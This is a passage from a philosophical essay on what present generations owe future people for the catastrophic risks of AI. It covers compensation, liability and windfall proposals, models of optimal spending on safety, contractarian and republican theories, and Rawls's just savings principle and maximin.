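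A defender of risk-taking could answer that the same is true of driving. That is a fair reply if each person had good prospects beforehand, but it doesn't show that we should leave the victims with nothing when we could leave part of the inheritance in a form that survives a collapse, such as seed banks, printed manuals, simple tools and stores of food.

Such stores may be the better form of compensation even if they will probably never be needed. Suppose γ is 2 and there is a 10% chance of a collapse that cuts consumption to a fifth of today's average. Stores that raised it to three tenths of today's average would add 1.67 to each survivor's welfare, or 0.17 after allowing for the 10% probability. In the good outcome, the same extra consumption would add only 0.09 to the welfare of someone who has today's average, or 0.08 after allowing for the 90% probability. The stores are worth about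 twice as much because hungry people gain much more from a little extra. But they would not help anyone the collapse killed immediately.

The inheritance may also not reach the people exposed to the risk. Wealth that AI creates in 2040 could be gone by 2150, or belong to a few families, while everyone still faced the danger. Knowledge lasts better than money because using it does not use it up. Smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and nobody born since its eradication has had to pay to be free of it. A cure that AI discovers could also benefit people in 2200, if they can make and afford it.

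Future people have not accepted the price either. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest paying the hospital visitor what would have persuaded her to accept the radiation if the scientists had asked beforehand. We could estimate such a price for someone born in 2200, but she would not have agreed to it, and the amount depends on how rich she is, how much she values self-government and what else she could have chosen. Governments take land for railways and pay owners who never wanted to sell, but those owners can challenge the valuation in court, which future people cannot do. We should therefore set the price well above the minimum and avoid risks for which they might reasonably refuse any payment.

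### Waste funds, liability and windfalls

Some governments already collect money for dangers that will outlast the people who benefited. A 1982 American law charged utilities a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour of nuclear electricity to pay for the permanent disposal of their spent fuel. In Keating's terms, the people who used the electricity bore the cost. The government stopped collecting the fee in 2014, and the fund has grown to more than $40 billion, but the country still has no permanent repository for the fuel. Taxpayers have paid the utilities billions of dollars in damages because the government did not take the waste on time.

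The fund protects later people only if someone builds the repository. Even then, the repository would reduce their exposure to radiation but not compensate them for the remaining risk. An AI safety fund could fail in the same way. It would also face the problem that nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable AI system reliably safe, whereas engineers broadly know how to bury nuclear waste.

Liability law could make developers more careful, but it is a poor way to compensate future generations. A company can't pay out more than it owns, and few companies last two centuries. Victims must also show what caused their injuries. In an example from Handfield and Pisciotta, people already have a 10% chance of cancer, and a careless company raises it to 15%. The company probably causes a third of the cancers, but no patient can prove that it caused hers. Handfield and Pisciotta suggest that each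 patient could recover a share of her loss in proportion to the risk the company added. A historian in 2200 might have similar trouble tracing a collapse to a model released in 2028. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to prove that an AI system had caused an injury, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed charging developers before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages for the disaster risk. Suppose a system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion disaster and a 1 in 10 chance of causing a small accident through the same defect. The expected cost of the disaster is $10 billion, so a court would have to add $100 billion to the damages for the small accident. The threat could make a developer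 much more careful, which would make future people safer, but the money would go to people alive today.

Since hardly any company could pay such a sum, the proposal works best if developers must also carry insurance. An insurer would then inspect their systems and charge more for dangerous ones. This might work for accidents that cost billions, but it would work badly for extinction. Nobody would be left to file a claim, so an insurer that cares only about profit has no reason to charge for that risk.

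Another proposal, the *windfall clause*, would have AI companies promise in advance to give away much of any profits above an enormous threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. This would spread the gains more widely, and signing would cost companies almost nothing unless they became extraordinarily rich. But the clause pays out only if AI succeeds, and the money would probably go to people alive at the time unless some were reserved for later generations. Companies can also change such promises. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with the rest going to its nonprofit, but removed the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the nonprofit a stake of about a quarter instead.

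### How much should we spend on safety?

All these payments can be smaller if the risk is lower. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a mortality rate of roughly 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million when deciding whether a safety rule is worthwhile. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head.

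How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. In Jones's main case, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone after ten years. Research could eliminate at most half of this risk, and spending an entire year's output on it would eliminate a quarter. He finds it best to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67%. The best share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, or to 5.9% if research can eliminate only a fifth of the risk.

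Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different ones. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of output a year. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations, but zero in a third, because the risk was very small or research barely reduced it. The case for spending a great deal therefore depends on whether the field has enough useful safety work to absorb the money.

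Actual commitments are much smaller. In 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over four years, but it disbanded the team responsible less than a year later. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that only 1% to 3% of publications on AI are about safety. They calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption each year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as the most optimistic experts suggest. That figure is the value of eliminating the risk entirely, and no one is offering a way to do that for this amount.

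Spending more on safety can also mean less service for present customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between stronger AI, safety research and customers. The starting shares, including 5% for safety, are assumed rather than measured. In a scenario with a 25% chance that humans permanently lose control, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it early on, cuts the chance to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service over 18 months.

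Under the compensation formula, future people's welfare must rise by 33% to offset a 25% risk of losing everything, but by only 16% to offset a 14% risk. Two months of worse service for today's customers would therefore halve what we owe later people. Gan finds that taking computing power from customers is cheaper than slowing the development of stronger AI if customers can use most of the computing power that becomes available once development is complete. Otherwise, slowing development can be cheaper. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research. Such a tax would make the people who benefit pay, as Keating recommends.

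### Is safety spending compensation, or care already owed?

Spending on safety lowers the risk to future people but doesn't compensate them for the risk that remains. A driver who replaces his worn brakes hasn't compensated the pedestrians he passes, because he owed them working brakes before he set off. Similarly, if a developer spends $1 billion to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 3%, treating that spending as compensation for the remaining 3% would count its benefit twice. Future people should get the lower risk, and then an inheritance large enough to make up for the remaining risk.

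It is hard to say how much care we already owe. Zipursky reports Keating's view that a reasonable person gives security priority over cost. On that view, a carmaker should fit a vital safety device that will save only a few people, even if millions of buyers have to pay for it. An AI developer should likewise take vital precautions before claiming credit for anything extra, even if those precautions delay a product that millions of people want.

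Jones's figure of 15.8% gives no weight to anyone born later, so if his assumptions were right, even a generation that cared only about itself would spend that much, and it could hardly call the money a gift to future people. When he gives future generations as much weight as one more population the size of today's, the optimal figure rises to 29.5%. The additional 13.7 percentage points are for the sake of future people. But the danger in his model is extinction within ten years, so the money helps to ensure that those people exist rather than compensating anyone for a risk they face.

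Spending on safety can be compensation when it reduces a danger that the developers did not create and had no duty to remove. Suppose AI adds one percentage point to the risk that a person born in 2200 dies in a catastrophe, and the developers also pay for vaccines that cut her risk of dying in a natural pandemic by two points. She is then less likely to die in a catastrophe than if they had done nothing, and both the harm and the benefit are changes in her risk of death. She also doesn't have to survive the AI risk first to benefit, because a vaccine can save her in 2210 even if AI causes a famine in 2230.

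The same doubt applies to wealth. If we already owe future people a decent level of savings and working institutions, we can't also use that inheritance to compensate them for endangering them. A father who owes his daughter school fees does not make up for crashing her bicycle by paying those fees. Only the part of the inheritance that exceeds both what we already owe future people and what they would have had without AI can count as compensation.

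## If justice rests on mutual advantage, do future people have any claim against risk?

We need to compensate people born in 2200 for a risk only if we owe them something for endangering them. *Mutual advantage* is the view that principles of justice are terms that leave each party better off than they would be with no agreement. People born in 2200 can't help or hurt us, so on this view it seems we can't owe them anything as a matter of justice.

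### Hume's weaker creatures

In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked when people need rules of justice. If food and clothing were as plentiful as air, nobody would need property. After a shipwreck, people seize whatever will keep them afloat without asking who owns it. Property is useful between these extremes, when goods are moderately scarce and people are neither wholly selfish nor wholly generous. John Rawls later called these conditions the *circumstances of justice*.

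Hume also thought that justice requires some equality of power. He imagined rational creatures among us who were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us feel their resentment. He thought humanity would oblige us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us.

The philosopher David Gauthier built a full theory on similar ideas in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Suppose two villages fish the same lake. Each catches more by overfishing, whatever the other does, but if both overfish they end up with less than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Gauthier argued that it is rational for each village to be disposed to hold back, provided it expects the other to do the same. Arrhenius (1999) explains in *Mutual Advantage Contractarianism and Future Generations* that this approach is attractive because, if it works, we can tell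 someone who asks why he should be moral that it is for his own good.

Two AI companies that would both be safer if both slowed down are in the same position as the villages, so on Gauthier's theory they have reason to make and keep an agreement. But neither has such a reason to restrain itself for people who can't do anything in return. Gauthier accepted that animals and people born with severe disabilities fall outside "a morality tied to mutuality".

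### Why the theory excludes posterity

The argument for excluding posterity has four steps.

1. A principle of justice binds a person only if he does better under an agreement that includes it than under no agreement.
2. Limiting the risks he imposes on someone costs him something, and he recovers that cost only if the person he protects can help or hurt him.
3. Posterity can't help or hurt anyone alive now.
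4. So no principle of justice limits the risks that people alive now impose on posterity.

Hubin's *Justice and Future Generations* similarly concludes that obligations between people whose lives never overlap could not come from mutual benefit or even an implicit agreement. Later people may continue our projects, but they can't bargain with us over this once we are dead. Reglitz (2016), in *The Practice-Independence of Intergenerational Justice*, adds that it would be unreasonable to make future people maintain our projects in exchange for our not destroying the climate.

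If the argument is sound, a developer who accepts a 30% chance of a collapse in 2200 in exchange for slightly higher profits does no injustice to the people who would starve. The same is true at 1% or 90%, whether or not he leaves them any benefits.

A catastrophe in 2040 would threaten people alive now, who can vote, sue, strike or refuse to do business with the developer. They may therefore insist on precautions, some of which would also protect later generations. But a precaution that helped only people born in 2200 would not be part of the bargain. A developer might take it out of benevolence, but justice as mutual advantage would not require it.

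Parents might refuse to cooperate with anyone who did not protect their distant descendants. However, Gauthier wanted principles that people would accept even if they took no interest in one another's welfare. If the bargain also reflects whom people happen to love, future people will get only as much protection as people alive now want to give them.

### A chain of overlapping generations

Gauthier did not think his theory allowed us to ignore the distant future. He pointed out that generations overlap, so everyone deals with people both older and younger than herself, and the younger ones will later deal with people younger still. The terms she accepts from her elders must therefore leave her able to offer acceptable terms to people younger than her, and so on indefinitely.

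In an example from Arrhenius, a woman hopes her daughter will look after her in old age. The daughter expects to need care from a younger cousin, who will provide it only if he has £10,000. If the woman doesn't set this money aside for him, the daughter will save for her own old age instead of caring for her mother. As long as other care would cost the woman more than £10,000, she gains by providing for the cousin, even if she dies before he is born.

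The philosopher Kevin Sauvé objected that Gauthier's kind of cooperation could never start. If each generation saves for the next only when earlier generations have saved, the first generation won't save and neither will anyone after it. Joseph Heath replied in *Intergenerational Cooperation and Distributive Justice* (1997) that we should treat the problem as a repeated game.

Arrhenius gives a simplified version of Heath's game, in which four people of different ages share a cornfield during each twenty-year period. If *x* of them cooperate, each cooperator gets 2*x* and anyone who doesn't cooperate gets 2*x* + 3. If nobody cooperates, each gets 3. People in their last period never cooperate, because nobody can punish them afterwards. A woman who cooperates in her first three periods therefore gets 6 + 6 + 6 + 9 = 27 over her life. If she refuses in her first period, everyone stops cooperating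 from the next period on, and she gets 7 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 16.

Suppose today's farmers could use a fertiliser that increases their own harvest but permanently destroys the soil eighty years later. Just before the soil fails, nobody will have a reason to cooperate, because cooperation is about to end. People in the preceding period can foresee this, so they won't cooperate either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period back to the present. Heath concludes that today's farmers should leave the soil intact for their own sake, and that every generation has an effective threat against all earlier ones. He notes that the non-identity problem doesn't arise, because the argument depends on self-interest and not on any obligation to posterity.

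Reglitz describes how Heath developed the idea in 2013 using pensions, an example of ascending reciprocity. Such a scheme must have no foreseeable end, because the last generation would pay in and receive nothing. Heath concluded from such examples that the circumstances of justice hold between us and all future generations.

Heath (2025), in *Intergenerational and intragenerational cooperation*, has since distinguished three parts of a pension. He thinks only the retirement system involves cooperation between generations. The other two protect people against outliving their savings and against poor investment returns, essentially by pooling risks among members of the same cohort. Pensions therefore show that generations can cooperate to support people in old age, but not that they exchange risks.

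### A harm that breaks no link

A smaller model shows what such a chain would and wouldn't prevent. Suppose each generation lives through youth and old age. The young give up 1 unit to care for the old, who gain 3, and people receive care only if they kept the practice going when they were young. A generation that takes part therefore has a net gain of 2, while one that refuses gets 0.

After caring for its parents, the first generation discovers a policy that would make it 2 units better off. The policy would make the fourth generation 10 units worse off, but only after everyone in the third had died. If each stage of life lasts forty years and the first generation is young now, the fourth will be old in 2200.

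| Generation | Net gain without the policy | Net gain with the policy | Net gain with the policy if it refuses to care for its elders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 4 | Already cared for them |
| Second | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Fourth | 2 | −8 | −10 |

The fourth generation suffers the harm whatever it does, and refusing to care for the third would only make it worse off. The third generation can count on that care, so it has reason to look after the second, which has reason to look after the first. The second and third generations lose nothing from the policy, so only the fourth has reason to object, and by then the first generation is long dead. Raising the harm from 10 to 1,000 would not change anyone's decision.

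If the policy were certain to kill the fourth generation before it could care for the third, Heath's threat would work. The third generation would expect no care and would refuse to look after the second, which would then refuse to look after the first. The first generation would save 2 but lose care worth 3.

But developers impose only a chance of extinction. If *p* is the probability that the fourth generation dies before it can help, the third contributes 1 and expects to receive 3(1 − *p*), so it still gains from cooperating whenever *p* is below two-thirds. Even with a 50% chance of extinction, everyone would go on cooperating and the first generation would keep its saving. Heath notes that his model can allow for uncertainty about when the game will end. This makes the model more realistic, but it also means that the threat of possible extinction may not deter anyone.

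The generations could follow a stricter rule, under which the second refuses to care for the first if the first adopts the policy, and the third doesn't hold this refusal against the second. The first generation would then lose 3 to save 2, so it would drop the policy. This rule is stable, because the second generation would avoid the burden of providing care and still receive care itself. But a rule that ignores the policy is also stable, and self-interest alone doesn't lead the generations to choose the rule that protects the fourth. If the policy saved the first generation more than 3, it would adopt the policy even under the stricter rule.

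### Arrhenius's objections

Arrhenius finds the same weakness in Heath's game. He imagines a fertiliser that raises today's harvest but, eighty years later, ruins the soil for twenty years. A person who is young just before the ruin gets a lifetime payoff of 22 if she cooperates whenever it is worthwhile, and at most 14 if she refuses at the start. She therefore cooperates, so today's farmers face no penalty for using the fertiliser. Once the soil recovered, later farmers could use the fertiliser again and ruin the soil for another generation.

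In another of his examples, the fertiliser permanently reduces the harvest until cooperating is barely better than not cooperating. Later people are much poorer but still have a reason to cooperate. In a third, the fertiliser also kills the fish and game that people could live on without cooperating, so they get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they don't. They therefore have to cooperate. A survivable AI collapse could have the same effect, because hungry people who depend on their neighbours' crops can't stop cooperating.

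Heath accepts that his game has several stable outcomes, some of them inefficient. To choose among them, he proposes an imaginary bargain in which the generations share the gains roughly equally. Arrhenius replies that people today have no reason to expect later generations to insist on such a split, since it would be irrational for them to refuse whatever gains were left. He also asks why we need the argument from self-interest if the imaginary bargain determines how the gains are shared.

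Arrhenius also distrusts Heath's method of reasoning backwards from the end. He suspects that Heath's argument may be a paradox like that of the surprise exam, in which a professor tells her class that there will be an exam next week on a day they don't expect. The students rule out Friday, because by Friday morning they would know it was coming. With Friday gone, they rule out Thursday for the same reason, and eventually the whole week. Then the exam takes place on Tuesday and surprises them.

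Reglitz doubts that even pensions are as stable as Heath needs them to be. A younger generation would have a reason to leave the scheme if it were rich enough to save for itself, or so small that supporting its parents became too expensive. AI could weaken the scheme further, because people who expected robots to look after them in old age would have less to fear if their children refused to support them.

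### What if the generations never meet?

Gosseries and Meyer write in *Intergenerational Justice and Its Challenges* that the lack of overlap between generations, which they distinguish from distance in time, is a particular problem for mutual advantage theories. A developer does not overlap with someone born a year after his death, but he can predict her needs fairly well. He does not overlap with someone born three hundred years later either, and he knows much less about how she will live.

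Stephen Gardiner, the philosopher who warned of "time bombs", describes a *pure intergenerational problem* in which generations never overlap and each can take a benefit that harms those who come later. Suppose each generation can gain 2 from a policy that leaves the next one 10 worse off. If every generation adopts it, the first ends up with 2 and each later one with −8. If none does, they all end up with 0. Every generation after the first would therefore prefer that nobody adopted the policy. But once the first generation has adopted it, the second has already lost 10 by the time it can choose. It will end up with −8 if it adopts the policy and −10 if it doesn't, so it also passes the harm on.

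Gardiner's *A Contract on Future Generations?* describes cooperation between generations as a harder problem than the prisoner's dilemma. In the fishing villages' dilemma, both sides lose if both overfish, so both would gain from an agreement. Among generations, the first has nothing to gain from an agreement, and the second can't make one with the dead. If the first generation held back out of kindness, the second would still gain 2 by passing a loss of 10 to the third.

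In real life generations overlap, which helps support claims against dangers that arrive soon. A developer's children can object to a risk they will face themselves, but they have no such self-interested reason to object to one that will affect only people born after their deaths.

### Who else does the theory leave out?

Some philosophers may accept that we owe future people nothing as a matter of justice. But Brian Barry argued that if justice rests on mutual advantage, powerless people alive today have no claim to it either. Suppose an empire with machine guns wants the land of a small tribe. The tribe can't defend itself and has nothing to offer that the empire couldn't take. On the mutual advantage view, the empire does the tribe no injustice by driving it out. Barry rejected this conclusion because he thought people most need the protection of justice when they are weak.

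Hume wrote that Europeans' great superiority over American Indians had tempted them to imagine they were dealing with something like his weaker creatures, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. That suggests the Europeans were wrong about how unequal the two sides were. Barry objects that the conquest would have been unjust even if they had been right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites him for the view that a person can have a valid claim of justice against someone she cannot harm or benefit.

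AI could make this problem much larger. If machines did all the work that a poor country's people now sell abroad, richer countries would no longer need their labour. On a mutual advantage theory, people who lost their bargaining power this way could also lose their claims of justice, even though they had done nothing wrong and needed those claims more than before.

Arrhenius and Andersson, in *Contractualism and Future Generations*, separate the question of who has duties of justice from the question of who is owed them, which mutual advantage treats as one. A baby can't have duties, but most people think we can still treat her unjustly. If justice is a bargain for mutual benefit, only those who can keep their side of it have any claim under it. Most babies will qualify when they grow up and can help or hurt others, but posterity never will, because it can't help or hurt us.

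Contractarians usually reply that justice is only one part of morality. A man who lets a helpless neighbour starve may be cruel even if he isn't unjust, and Hume thought we should treat creatures weaker than us gently. Similarly, a developer who risks a famine in 2200 may be callous. This reply means contractarians don't have to approve of whatever the strong do to the weak.

But benevolence protects people less than justice does, since duties owed to particular people usually come first, as Kumar noted. A person who depends on kindness also can't demand it as something she is owed. Reglitz quotes the philosopher Jean Hampton's objection that, on theories of this kind, the people we cooperate with have only instrumental value, so we have no reason to respect anyone whose cooperation we don't need.

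A contractarian could answer that these objections assume the moral beliefs he wants to justify. Gauthier tried to give even a selfish person a reason to be just, which would be a real achievement. Unsurprisingly, such a reason would not extend to dealings with people who have no power. But this shows at most that a selfish person has no reason to protect posterity. Posterity could still have a claim on us, unless every claim of justice has to appeal to self-interest, which Barry denies.

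The economist Hans-Peter Weikard argues that contractarians face a dilemma, because a theory based on weak assumptions, such as self-interest, violates basic moral intuitions, while adding stronger assumptions seems to make it incoherent. Rawls added stronger assumptions and departed from mutual advantage by having people choose principles without knowing which generation they belong to.

### Is power over posterity a form of domination?

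On Gauthier's theory, future people have no claim because people alive now have all the power. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) argues that such power can itself make it wrong to impose a risk. The paper draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, which holds that a person is unfree if someone else can interfere with her choices at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but he is still unfree because the master could change his mind.

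Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a case from Chandler, Arizona, where Google tested self-driving taxis on public streets. A car nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, and his family complained that nobody had asked whether they wanted to take part in the test. Although nobody was hurt and the family might eventually benefit from safer cars, Maheshwari and Nyholm think the family had a serious complaint, because the company controlled how much danger they faced and they had no say.

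In such cases, the person who imposes the risk typically has more power than the person exposed to it, who depends on him and can't control how he uses that power. But domination doesn't require unequal power. Two drunk drivers who put each other in equal danger can dominate each other, so reciprocity doesn't make their driving permissible, although the comparable-risk version of the test would suggest that it does.

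Hansson requires that a system of risk-taking work to the exposed person's advantage. Maheshwari and Nyholm would add that the system must not involve domination. Paying someone for a risk may leave her just as dependent as before, so they suggest giving people a part in the decision and a way to contest it.

People born in 2200 seem to be a clear case of domination, because their safety will depend on our choices and they have no way to contest them. But Maheshwari and Nyholm focus on adults, and they note that Philip Pettit, the republican philosopher whose account they follow, also limits his theory to how we treat fellow adults. They discuss the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who edited the genes of twin girls before birth and exposed them to a risk of cancer and other genetic problems. They allow that a duty of care may explain what was wrong with this better than domination does.

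Future people need not be excluded because of age, since many of those harmed by an AI catastrophe in 2200 would be adults by then. The gap in time is a bigger difficulty. A slave has to watch his master's moods and flatter him because the master could turn on him at any moment. Nobody in 2200 will need to flatter a developer who died in 2080, because he can no longer change his mind. His power over them will have ended before they were born, although its effects may remain.

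It is also unclear whether he interferes with them. Reglitz argues that we don't coerce future people merely by leaving them fewer options. Someone who marries removes an option from everyone else who hoped to marry the same person, but she doesn't coerce them. A defender of the domination view could answer that a bomb with a two-hundred-year timer makes a street unsafe as surely as one with a two-minute timer. The person who sets the long timer decides at will what later people can safely do, and they can never hold him to account.

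If this answer works, it may apply too widely, because every generation has unchecked power over posterity, even one that never builds AI and leaves the world in excellent condition. Like the kind master, that generation could have chosen otherwise. Maheshwari and Nyholm face a similar objection about people who play frisbee in a park and slightly endanger passers-by. They reply that domination may count against an activity without making it wrong overall, because the benefits can outweigh it. A sea wall could be permissible for the same reason. They could still insist that benefits alone are not enough to justify a serious risk of catastrophe, as they do for the tests in Arizona.

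Future people can't take part in the decision, so the remedy Maheshwari and Nyholm favour is unavailable to them. Whether anything else could help depends on what makes power arbitrary. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit called interference arbitrary if nothing forces the person responsible to take account of the interests and ideas of those affected. On the later account that Maheshwari and Nyholm use, the people subject to the power must control it themselves, which future people can never do. On the earlier account, a regulator that could stop a launch on behalf of people not yet born would make a developer's power over them less arbitrary. But the regulators would also be people alive now, and nobody born in 2200 could remove them for failing at their job.

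## What does Rawls's theory put in the place of reciprocity?

People born in 2200 can't bargain with us or dismiss a regulator who neglects them. The American philosopher John Rawls thought justice still protects them, although he too saw society as a scheme of cooperation for everyone's benefit. As Gentile and Sacconi explain, he placed reciprocity between impartiality and mutual advantage. Everyone should gain from cooperating, but on terms that each person can reasonably accept as fair, so the strong can't dictate terms to the weak.

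Within a single generation, Rawls applied this idea through the *difference principle*, which allows some people to have more than others only if the inequality also benefits the worst off. Surgeons may earn more than porters, for example, if the higher pay brings poor patients better care. But when a poor generation saves and its successors grow rich, the savers are the worst off, and nothing their successors do can help them. Across generations, the difference principle therefore seems to forbid saving. Rawls added a separate *just savings principle* to govern what each generation must preserve and accumulate for its successors.

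### Why the parties might save nothing

Rawls chose principles of justice using a thought experiment, the *original position*. Imaginary parties agree on the rules of their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*, which hides whether they are rich or poor, what talents they have and what they want from life. Each tries to do as well as she can for herself, but she can't tailor the rules to her own advantage because she might turn out to be anyone.

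The veil also hides which generation the parties belong to, so they don't know whether their society uses ox-carts or computers. They do know that they are all alive at the same time. Rawls rejected an assembly of everyone who will ever live because he thought it would "stretch fantasy too far". He wanted a device anyone could use at any time, just by reasoning as if she lacked certain information.

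The parties know that they are contemporaries, which gives them a reason to save nothing. Earlier generations either saved or didn't, and the parties can't change that. Either way, the parties will have more to spend if they keep everything, so they agree that nobody has a duty to save for posterity.

By the same reasoning, they would permit a technology that enriched them and might cause a famine two centuries later, since they would be dead by then.

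### Rawls's two repairs

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls changed what the parties care about by treating them as heads of families who want their descendants to do well. To find a fair rate of saving, a father compares what he would put aside for his sons with what he would feel entitled to claim from his own father.

The philosopher Jane English objected that this assumes the conclusion. Picchio (2024) explains in *Rawls on Just Savings and Economic Growth* that Rawls was supposed to derive a duty to save from a fair choice, but he got it by assuming that the parties already wanted to provide for their successors. Brian Barry objected that a principle of justice shouldn't depend on natural parental feeling. A man who dislikes children has the same duty as a devoted father not to ruin the world for them.

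Family feeling works even less well for risk. Rawls thought that if no generation had a complaint against the one before it, none could have a complaint against any other, however distant. This is plausible for capital, because schools and knowledge usually reach people's great-grandchildren through their children. But the harms Gardiner calls "time bombs" can skip generations, so a developer's own children may have no complaint even if later people do.

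In Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993), the parties no longer care about their descendants, but they must choose a savings principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. If a party wants her ancestors to have saved a tenth of their income, she must accept the same rate for her own generation at the same level of wealth. Rawls credited this approach to Thomas Nagel and Derek Parfit, and acknowledged that English had found it independently. This approach deals better with delayed dangers, because someone born in 2200 can object to what people did in 2026 as easily as to what her parents did.

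### How much should each generation save?

Rawls didn't think anyone could calculate exact saving rates, but he outlined a fair schedule. A poor society saves a small share of its income, because saving is harder for people who have little, and a richer one saves a larger share. This *accumulation phase* ends once just institutions are secure. In the *steady state* that follows, people need only maintain what they have. Rawls counted knowledge, skills and culture as capital, along with machines and factories.

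As an invented example, suppose that each unit a generation saves raises every later generation's income by five units, and that a society needs an income of 225 units to secure just institutions.

| Generation | Income | Share saved | Left to spend | Left to spend if nobody ever saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 4% | 96 | 100 |
| Second | 120 | 5% | 114 | 100 |
| Third | 150 | 10% | 135 | 100 |
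| Fourth and later | 225 | 0% | 225 | 100 |

Saving stops at 225 even if the fourth generation could make its successors twice as rich. Rawls wanted people to save so that later generations could have secure liberties and fair institutions. He thought this didn't take great wealth, and that beyond some point wealth was more likely to be a hindrance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore interprets the principle as setting a threshold of what is enough. But Rawls also held that people in the steady state should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

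Everyone from the second generation on gains from the schedule, but the first generation has 4 units less to spend. Its members had no predecessors to save for them, so Rawls's second repair gives them a burden and no benefit. As Picchio points out, Rawls can't just assume the parties belong to some later generation, since that would be as arbitrary as assuming they love their descendants.

### From saving to risk

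Rawls wrote about how much a generation should save for later ones, but said little about how much danger it may create for them. His second repair suggests a similar rule for risk: *a generation may not endanger the conditions of just institutions more than it would want every earlier generation in similar circumstances to have endangered them.* Those conditions include working courts, basic liberties and enough wealth to maintain them. The rule compares generations in similar circumstances because Rawls's savings rates also vary with how rich a society is.

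The rule covers a permanent loss of control even if people remain comfortable, whereas a welfare threshold and Ekeli's norm do not. Those people would have lost the power to govern themselves, which is part of what Rawls thought earlier generations should save for.

It also covers the whole series of gambles. Small risks add up if every generation takes one, so a party can't judge her own generation's gamble as though it were the only one.

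Risk should probably have a stricter limit than the savings schedule suggests. If the second generation in the table saved nothing, the third would have an income of 120 instead of 150, and the society would secure just institutions one generation late. Later generations can make up for the missed saving but not for a permanent loss of control.

### A poor generation's gamble and a rich one's

In a hypothetical society too poor to pay for courts and schools, a new technology has a 95% chance of making its members' grandchildren rich enough to afford them, and a 5% chance of causing a collapse from which the society never recovers. Without the technology, just institutions have only a 30% chance of ever arising. Someone born much later would want this generation to have taken the gamble, because it more than triples her chance of living under just institutions.

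The answer changes if the society could reach just institutions by saving. Suppose the schedule in the table has a 99% chance of success. People in the third generation might still prefer the gamble, since saving won't secure just institutions until the fourth. But the gamble would give everyone born afterwards a 95% chance of just institutions instead of 99%, and there may be a great many of them. A party who doesn't know when she lives would probably want the poor generation to save.

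Suppose a rich society already has just institutions, and AI would triple its income but has a 1% chance of destroying those institutions for good. Rawls thought that once people can effectively exercise their basic liberties, they won't trade them for more money. On his view, the extra income therefore isn't a good enough reason to take the risk. A developer would have to show that AI reduces the overall danger to just institutions, by removing more danger from war and pandemics than it adds.

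This may be too strict. If AI had a one in a billion chance of ending self-government and would cure cancer, most people would surely want an earlier generation to have built it, however rich that generation was. Rawls's remark about the choice of principles suggests a looser limit. He said we are more reluctant to take great risks for our descendants than for ourselves, and do so only when we can't avoid the uncertainty or when the probable gains are so large, on objective evidence, that our descendants would think it irresponsible to refuse, even if things later went badly. This test would allow the tiny risk for a cancer cure, and the poor society's gamble when it has no other way out, but not a 1% risk of losing self-government for a higher income.

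We have to imagine what our descendants would think of our choices before we know how those choices turn out. Many people today are glad that the British of 1800 burned coal and industrialised, but they know that industrialisation made their countries rich. Knowing that a gamble succeeded makes it seem wiser than it was, so the parties should ask what they would want earlier generations to have done on the evidence available at the time.

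It is also unclear whether the world of 2026 is the poor society or the rich one. Rawls designed the savings principle for a single society, but an AI catastrophe could destroy institutions everywhere. A country with failing courts and hungry citizens might have good reason to accept the risk from AI if doing so could lift it out of poverty. But if the developers work in rich countries and most of the profits stay there, the poor country faces the danger without that benefit.

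### Does maximin forbid every catastrophic risk?

Readers often associate Rawls with *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is best. In one of his examples, two investments could each lose hundreds of dollars, while a third will earn at least $500. Maximin favours the third, even though one of the others might earn $1,400. Maximin seems to forbid developing AI, since the worst outcome is human extinction.

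Rawls recommended maximin only under three conditions, which Picchio lists: people have no way to estimate the probabilities, they have little to gain beyond what maximin guarantees, and the other options could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. AI clearly meets the third condition. It partly meets the first, since experts' estimates differ so much. Whether people have little to gain depends on who they are. A healthy citizen of a rich democracy may not need much more than she has, but a man dying of cancer may need a cure more than anything else.

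If we used maximin anyway, it would forbid far too much. A vaccine laboratory might accidentally release a deadly virus. However small the chance of such an accident, maximin would require closing the laboratory unless closing it could have a comparably bad outcome. Rawls himself described a choice where the rule gives an absurd answer. One option pays either nothing or a million dollars, and the other pays either a millionth of a dollar or one dollar. Maximin favours the second because its worst outcome, a millionth of a dollar, is better than nothing. Rawls accepted that this would be irrational, but thought such cases wouldn't arise when people choose the basic institutions of a society.

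Maximin can also forbid too little. Humanity might die out without advanced AI, perhaps in a pandemic that AI could have stopped. If extinction is the worst outcome of both building AI and not building it, maximin gives us no reason to prefer either. We could break the tie by choosing the option that makes extinction less likely, but then we would be using the probabilities that maximin leaves out.

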